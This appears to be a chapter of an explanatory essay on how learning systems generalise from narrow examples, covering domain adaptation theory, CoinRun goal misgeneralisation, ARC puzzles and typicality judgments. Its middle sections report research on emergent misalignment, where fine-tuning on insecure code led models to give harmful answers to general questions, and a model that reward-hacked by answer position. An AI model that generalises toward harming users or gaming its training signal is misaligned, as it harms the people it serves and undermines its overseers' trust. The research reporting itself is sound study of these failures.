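Suppose a program has seen the odd numbers from 1 to 1,999, all labelled "no", and now has to label the even numbers from 2 to 2,000, which it is given without labels. It can only learn rules of the form "yes below some number, no from there on".

The source error can be zero, since "always no" fits every odd number. The distance is tiny, because any stretch of the number line contains almost equal shares of the odd and the even numbers. But λ is 0 if the even numbers are all "no" and 100% if they are all "yes", because no rule of this form separates odd numbers from even ones. The program has the same data in both cases. However it labels the even numbers, its errors in the two cases add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more.

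The example is adapted from Ben-David, Luu and colleagues' *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010). They proved that for any learning method and any number of labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples, some case like this gives the method at least an even chance of being wrong on at least half the target. This holds even if the distance is arbitrarily small and no input changes its label between source and target. They proved a matching result for cases where λ is small but the distance is not. Together with the bound, these results mean that a small distance and a small λ are enough together, but neither is enough alone.

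Like the no-free-lunch theorems, this shows that learning requires some assumption, not that it usually fails. Nobody would expect odd and even numbers to differ like this without a reason. One labelled even number would also settle which of the two possibilities is true.

The same is nearly true of the coloured digits. On test pictures where the colour and shape rules disagree, the shape rule is right about 96% of the time (0.675/0.70). One such picture, with its label, is therefore better evidence about which rule to use in the test environment than any number of pictures from the training environments.

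### The number of environments

A developer who has no labels from the target can still collect more training environments. Two environments were enough to expose colour as a spurious feature, but it was the only one. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out how many environments are enough when there is more than one spurious feature.

Suppose two hospitals supply X-rays. Apart from the real signs of disease, the brightness of the picture and the size of its printed caption both go with the diagnosis. For patients who are ill, the two features have these average scores, and for healthy patients the averages are the same with a minus sign:

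| Hospital | Brightness | Caption size | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +3 | +4 |
| B | +3 | +1 | +4 |
| C | +1 | +1 | +2 |

Suppose also that the scores vary around these averages by the same amount in all three hospitals. Each feature is more reliable in one of the first two hospitals than in the other, so comparing A with B shows that it is unstable. But the sum of the two features averages +4 in both, so it looks stable. Adding the sum to a rule that uses only the signs of disease also makes the rule more accurate in both hospitals, so invariant risk minimisation will select the rule that includes it. Data from the third hospital show that the sum is unstable too, and no other mixture of the two features is stable across all three.

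A mixture of d spurious features has d adjustable weights, and each environment adds one condition they must satisfy. With d environments or fewer, some mixture usually satisfies every condition. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that in their model, where the inputs are a linear mixture of features with bell-shaped distributions, the best solution to invariant risk minimisation ignores the spurious features if and only if there are more than d environments. They assumed unlimited examples from each environment, so more data from the same hospitals would not help.

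Photographs probably have far more spurious features than any developer has environments. When the inputs are not a linear mixture, having more than d environments may still not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a rule that matches the ideal one on nearly all the training data but relies on spurious features in any environment far enough from the training ones. With 1,000 spurious dimensions, their formula allows the two rules to differ on fewer than one training example in ten trillion, so nobody would notice the difference during training.

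Later methods need fewer environments because they assume more about how environments differ:

| Method | Environments that are enough for d spurious dimensions | Main assumption about the spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant risk minimisation | d + 1 | their averages differ between environments |
| Iterative feature matching | a number that grows with log d | their spreads and correlations vary partly at random between environments |
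| Subspace recovery from variances | 2 | they all have the same variance within an environment, but a different one in each of the two |

*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method in the last row. The method takes the examples with one label, compares their variance in each direction between the two environments, and discards every direction in which the variance differs. If the assumption holds, this removes all the spurious features at once, even if there are thousands. But if X-ray brightness varied equally at both hospitals and only the variance of caption size differed, the method would keep brightness.

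In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) proposed a method that takes a few new environments in each round and keeps only the combinations of features that vary in the same way in all of them. If each round removed half of the remaining spurious dimensions, ten rounds would reduce 1,024 to one. They proved that ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation can still fail with d environments under the same assumption. They also found a method that needs only a fixed number of environments, but called it "extremely brittle" because it depends so closely on their model.

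*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) instead drops several of the assumptions in Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, such as bell-shaped distributions, and its method again needs more than d environments. A developer with five hospitals can therefore have a guarantee only by assuming a lot about how hospitals differ, and five hospitals provide little evidence for checking such an assumption.

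### Comparisons with ordinary training

Early tests on other data gave invariant risk minimisation little support. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tried it on a different version of the coloured digits, with two colours for each label, and split the training data into environments in two ways. Invariant risk minimisation did no better than ordinary training either time, although training on grey pictures worked perfectly.

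In 2021 two of the method's inventors, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, published DomainBed, a standard set of tests, and used it to compare 14 methods on seven image datasets under the same conditions. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), the comparison showed that most of the improvements reported until then came from inconsistent testing, not from better methods. Chen and colleagues also cite DomainBed as evidence that methods of this family do not consistently beat ordinary training in a fair comparison.

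A comparison can be unfair if a researcher tries several values of a setting such as c and reports the one that does best in the test environment. Choosing the value this way uses labelled target data, which the method is supposed to do without.

Wang and colleagues had better results when they applied subspace recovery to features from already trained networks. A version of the method that uses averages instead of variances consistently improved accuracy for the group of examples with the lowest accuracy in three image and text datasets. Improving accuracy for that group is a narrower aim than performing well in an unseen environment.

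Recent papers still describe the problem as unsolved. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) reports that reliance on spurious features, such as image backgrounds, rare words and clinical habits, is common across machine-learning benchmarks. In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), most of the existing methods tested on three collections with strong spurious features did poorly on the target, and some did worse than ordinary training. Many of these methods try to make source and target inputs look alike, which can match the backgrounds instead of the objects. The paper's own method beat ordinary training by 38.9 percentage points on pictures of birds, 49.5 on faces and 6.6 on coloured digits. However, it used some unlabelled examples from the target, and it was tested by its inventors, who are less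 neutral than outside testers would be.

Some methods do beat ordinary training on DomainBed, and *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) names two, SWAD and MIRO, as having set the standard there. SWAD looks for settings of the network where small changes barely affect the error, rather than comparing environments to find a stable rule. Another approach is to tell the program what may change. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) returns to the coloured digits with a method that uses a causal diagram like Pearl and Bareinboim's, in which someone has marked the colour as liable to differ in the target. If the diagram is right, the method can find the rule that does best in the worst case, but the knowledge in the diagram comes from outside the data.

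*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* describes two later collections that revealed weaknesses in the benchmarks themselves. On WILDS, which has ten sets of real data such as satellite images and tissue samples, large gaps in performance remained even for methods that did well on artificial tasks. NICO++ showed that earlier collections covered only a narrow range of the ways data can differ.

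Very large models often do well on these benchmarks, but the test environment may not be new to them, because their training data may include pictures from almost everywhere. *Domain-Aware Pruning* cites a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that this apparent success is often an "illusion", because the training data already contained material like the test data. If a model that saw thousands of sketches in training recognises a sketch of a dog, that is no evidence that it could have done so after seeing only photographs.

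## What trained systems inferred from narrow sets of examples

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained programs called *agents* to play it. They used *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts an agent to make actions that lead to reward more likely. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

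After the agents had learned to play well, the researchers moved the coin to a random place in each level. The agents still dodged monsters, but they generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" had earned the same reward in every training level, so training on 100,000 levels did no more to distinguish the two goals than training on one. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system stays competent in a new setting but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

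### What the CoinRun agents had learned

The agents might have learned either to move right or to head for the wall beside the coin. To find out which, the researchers made that wall permeable. All 114 times an agent reached the wall, it ran straight through, which fits "move right" better than "go to the wall".

The agent's second component, the *critic*, estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest just before the wall and were about the same whether or not a coin was visible. So the two components, trained on the same levels, had generalised different properties, and neither was the coin.

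The number of coins an agent collects is a poor measure of what it has learned, because coins often lie in its path. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment, their agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels, while a program that only ran or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. They attribute the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In another replication, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, made the coin invisible, and their agent's score hardly changed.

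### How many moved coins were enough

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in 0 to 20% of the levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failures, and larger shares reduced them further. A reader who commented on jbkjr and Langosco's *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), an early account of the work, read their graph of the failure rates as showing that 2% cut the failures to a third. The same reader noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share rose.

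Two per cent of 100,000 levels is 2,000. A single exception is enough to refute a universal law, but reinforcement learning can keep a rule that has 2,000 of them, because it compares average rewards and a rule that fails on only 2 per cent of levels still has a high average.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) made this argument exact in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for finding the cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in all but a share α of the levels. (This α is unrelated to the concentration parameter.) An agent that always goes to the corner averages at least 1 − α, while a perfect agent averages 1. If training stops once the agent's average is within ε of the best possible, the agent may still be following the corner rule whenever α ≤ ε. When one level in a hundred has the cheese elsewhere,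 the corner rule lowers the average score by at most 0.01 points per level.

They then trained agents on three such tasks in simple grid worlds. Each task had a rule that worked on most of the training levels but was not the intended one:

| Task | Unintended rule | Share of levels that had to separate the two rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | go to the corner | about 10% |
| Keys and chests | collect keys, even when there are more than enough | about 10% |
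| Cheese on a dish | go to the dish | about 1% |

Two of these tasks needed five times the 2% that CoinRun needed, although they look no harder to a person. The CoinRun figure therefore does not apply to every task.

The kind of variation matters too. Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within the last 20% of every CoinRun level, and their agent then found coins anywhere in a level. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar experiment with cheese in the corner of a maze, enlarging the region where the cheese could appear. The agent improved as the region grew, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

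Training can work with fewer exceptions if it seeks them out. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested training methods that keep returning to the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that always goes to the corner does badly when the cheese is elsewhere, so these levels come up increasingly often. In the corner task, every such method worked when only 1% of levels distinguished the rules. The most flexible method worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000, provided it could calculate the best possible score exactly. When it had to estimate that score in the keys-and-chests task, it did worse than ordinary training.

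This strategy fits Keynes's formula because it picks the cases most likely to be exceptions. It also has the same limitation, since it has no exceptions to return to if the available levels include none and the method cannot create any.

Armstrong and colleagues instead asked a person which goal was right, a question that 100,000 levels had not settled. Their method compared the training levels with unrewarded images from 50 levels where the coin had been moved, and produced two candidate goals. The person looked at a picture illustrating each goal and chose the right one. After further training towards that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of new levels. But the method is proprietary, its inventors ran the test, and they tried it on only one game.

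Sometimes the right generalisation depends on what the designer wanted. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training levels with red lines or yellow gems would have separated colour from shape, but the designer would first have had to decide which of the two to reward.

### Insecure code

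A *language model* learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then *fine-tune* it, training it further on a smaller set of examples to give it some skill or manner. These examples can have the same gap as the coin levels. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes how a model trained on multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always A came to choose answers by their position.

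In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on answers containing computer code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. This effect, which researchers now call *emergent misalignment*, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

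Two control experiments narrow down what the models generalised. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so training on code was not the cause. Fine-tuning on insecure code did not produce it either when the examples presented the code as educational, so the flaws alone cannot explain it. The remaining difference is the context, since flawed code helps someone who wants it for a lesson but not someone who expects working code. By Mill's method of difference, this suggests that the models had generalised something like "harm the user" rather than "write flawed code".

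Some questions draw out misaligned answers far more often than others, so a model's rate of misalignment depends heavily on which questions the researchers ask. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that 27.7% of a fine-tuned model's 2,100 answers were misaligned, with a 95% interval from 21.3% to 34.6%. That interval is as wide as one would expect from only about 170 independent answers.

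### Why a narrow lesson spread

One explanation is that the models already represented a kind of character before fine-tuning, and the insecure code switched it on. When a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a set of directions in these activations that existed before fine-tuning. When the researchers removed those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding the directions to the activations of a model without this fine-tuning made it give misaligned answers too.

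The directions overlap with another direction linked to the model's role as an assistant, so the researchers repeated the experiment after taking out the overlap. The rate was still zero, which suggests that removing the directions did not work simply by damaging the model's ability to act as an assistant. The answers had also become more coherent, which counts against general damage.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found further evidence that the original model affects the outcome. They could predict how well aligned the answers to particular test questions would be after the narrow fine-tuning from the model's activations for those questions beforehand. They also varied the training schedule to look for a model that fitted the narrow examples equally well without the broad misalignment, but found no strong example.

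The models may have learned something like an overhypothesis, as people do about Goodman's bags of marbles. From the writing of millions of people, they could have learned that a writer who is malicious about one subject is often malicious about others. A few thousand lines of bad code would then be evidence about the writer, and so about everything else the writer might say. Nobody has shown that this is how the models work, but it would explain why the educational examples had no such effect.

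The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* gives another explanation, that narrow fine-tuning "erodes" a model's safety training. That could partly explain the effects of training on insecure code, but it cannot explain every broad effect of narrow examples, because some involve nothing that safety training was meant to prevent.

### Outdated bird names

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reply with one of 208 obsolete bird names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) when asked to name a bird. The model then wrote like a nineteenth-century author in answers unrelated to birds. The researchers reported a much weaker effect in open models.

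In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) confirmed that the effect is weak in two small open models. They put a user's name, Michael, in front of every request for a bird. After fine-tuning on the outdated bird names alone, at most 10% of the answers to Michael's general questions sounded nineteenth-century.

They then added examples in which other users asked for a bird and got a name from the same book that is still in use. Even with these modern names added, the old-fashioned manner appeared in 72% of one model's answers to Michael and 77% of the other's, but rarely in answers to anyone else.

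Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model, which a small calculation can illustrate. Let a be how strongly the model links the old-fashioned manner with requests for birds, and b how strongly it links it with Michael. The outdated names always come with both, so they require only that

a + b = 1.

When a system is trained only on examples in which Michael asks for birds and gets old-fashioned names, the old-fashioned manner could depend on the subject, on Michael, or on any mix of the two. Training apparently ties it mostly to the subject, so Michael seldom gets old-fashioned answers to general questions. Adding examples in which other people ask for birds and get modern names rules out the subject as the cause. The manner must then depend on Michael alone, and he gets old-fashioned answers on every subject.

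Both experiments used the same outdated names, but adding contrasting cases changed which of the names' shared properties the model generalised from, just as an egg from June can change what we conclude from a hundred from January. So testing a set of examples on its own does not show what a model will learn when that set is combined with others.

Changing how the examples are presented has a similar limitation. Some developers add to the training examples an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model links the behaviour with the instruction and behaves well without it. But as Clarke and colleagues point out, earlier work found that the behaviour can come back when a request resembles the instruction. Their experiments suggest that adding ordinary, well-behaved examples can strengthen the link between the instruction and the behaviour.

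### Puzzles with three demonstrations

François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, to test how well a system picks up a new rule from very few cases. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The system then has to apply the rule to a new grid. According to *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), each puzzle has about three of these pairs on average.

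Having only three demonstrations is less limiting than it sounds. An egg can only be fresh or stale, but a 5 × 5 grid can be filled with ten colours in 10²⁵ ways. An unrelated rule would almost never produce the right grid by chance, so even one demonstration eliminates nearly all of the possible rules.

A few demonstrations can fit more than one rule. Suppose the largest shape turns red in each of three demonstrations, and it is also the shape furthest to the left. If the largest shape in a new grid is on the right, the demonstrations don't show which shape should turn red. A fourth demonstration would settle this only if its largest shape were not furthest to the left. People solve such puzzles because they share the designer's sense of which rules are natural.

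The ARC Prize Foundation reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version with the same format. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had reached 68.8% by February 2026.

The puzzles gave the later systems no more demonstrations than the earlier ones. The later systems did better because of what they brought to the puzzles, including their training and how they worked on each one. In the terms of the egg buyer, the newer models have a better prior. That is an achievement, because a good prior makes a few cases enough. But Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires skills, which also depends on how much experience went into the prior.

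Some trained systems inferred a great deal from narrow sets of examples. The best of 1,455 teams in the ARC Prize Foundation's 2025 competition scored 24% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that the winners needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach that score. On the original ARC puzzles, a network with only 7 million adjustable numbers scored 45% after training on puzzles of this type.

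Some of these systems also train on the demonstrations for the puzzle they are solving, along with many altered copies of them. A rotated copy, for example, is not a new observation. It helps only if the rule still works when the grid is turned, so the designers are assuming that orientation doesn't matter to the rule.

Large language models are harder to judge because their developers do not train them only on puzzles. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) concluded that the leading models' reasoning still depended on how much of the relevant knowledge their training had covered. They also warned of new forms of contamination, in which a model does well on a benchmark because of what it already knows about it. They wrote this in January, before the February survey of the field that reported the 68.8%, and neither their conclusion nor the score itself shows how much of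 that score came from such knowledge. People also bring a lifetime of experience with shapes and colours to these puzzles, so relying on prior knowledge is not cheating, but it makes "learned from three examples" a misleading description of both people and models.

### Whether a correct answer means the right rule

A system can also solve a puzzle without having found a rule that it can use in other ways. *PotARCin* (2026) tests this on the original ARC's training puzzles by asking models to define the rule, classify examples, generate new ones, edit grids and work backwards:

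| Model | Right output grid | Defined the rule | Passed all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 79.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 87.6% | 66.8% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 73.6% | 46.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 64.5% | 38.6% |

Scores fall from the first column to the last partly because a model has more chances to fail on five tests than on one. But if GPT-5.4's results on the five tests had been independent, it would have passed all five on only 34% of puzzles. It passed all five on 46.6%, so its passes tended to cluster on the same puzzles, as they would if it had found a usable rule for some puzzles and not for others.

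Claude produced the right grid 87.6% of the time and defined the rule correctly 66.8% of the time, so on at least a fifth of its attempts it got the grid right but the definition wrong. In those cases, it may have found the right rule but described it badly, or used a rule that works only on grids like those in the puzzle. The first three models ran at low effort settings, and newer models might do better.

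The foundation's latest test, ARC-AGI-3, replaces demonstrations with interactive environments that a system has to explore, so the system's score also depends on how well it chooses cases to learn from.

### From one kind of animal to another

Researchers have also asked language models the sort of question Osherson asked students: if some animals have an unfamiliar property, how likely is it that others do? People usually think a typical bird, such as a robin, is better evidence about birds in general than an unusual one, such as a penguin.

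*Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) reports a test of language models using invented properties such as "can dax". Models that predict the next word matched people's ratings somewhat better than models of similar size that fill in missing words. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones on this test, although they were better at identifying which animals are typical of their class. A model that identified a robin as a typical bird therefore did not necessarily treat it as better evidence about birds in general.

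In such tests, a model that has just read that robins can dax may give "can dax" a high probability in the next sentence, about another animal, because it tends to repeat phrases. Researchers therefore have to check whether the probability depends on how the two animals are related or would rise after any sentence containing that phrase.

A model can also agree with people without reasoning well. *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (2023) compares people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and some of the arguments it uses seem weaker to people when a premise is added. Osherson's students mistakenly made this kind of judgement about crows, peacocks and rabbits. A model that makes the same judgement resembles people more closely but reasons less well about birds.

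Both comparisons used models that are now several generations old, so they cannot show how current ones generalise. A new comparison would also have to allow for models having been trained on a great deal of text about real animals, quite possibly including the published experiments. Invented animals like the lorches would help, because the experimenter could decide what the animals have in common and give people and models exactly the same information.
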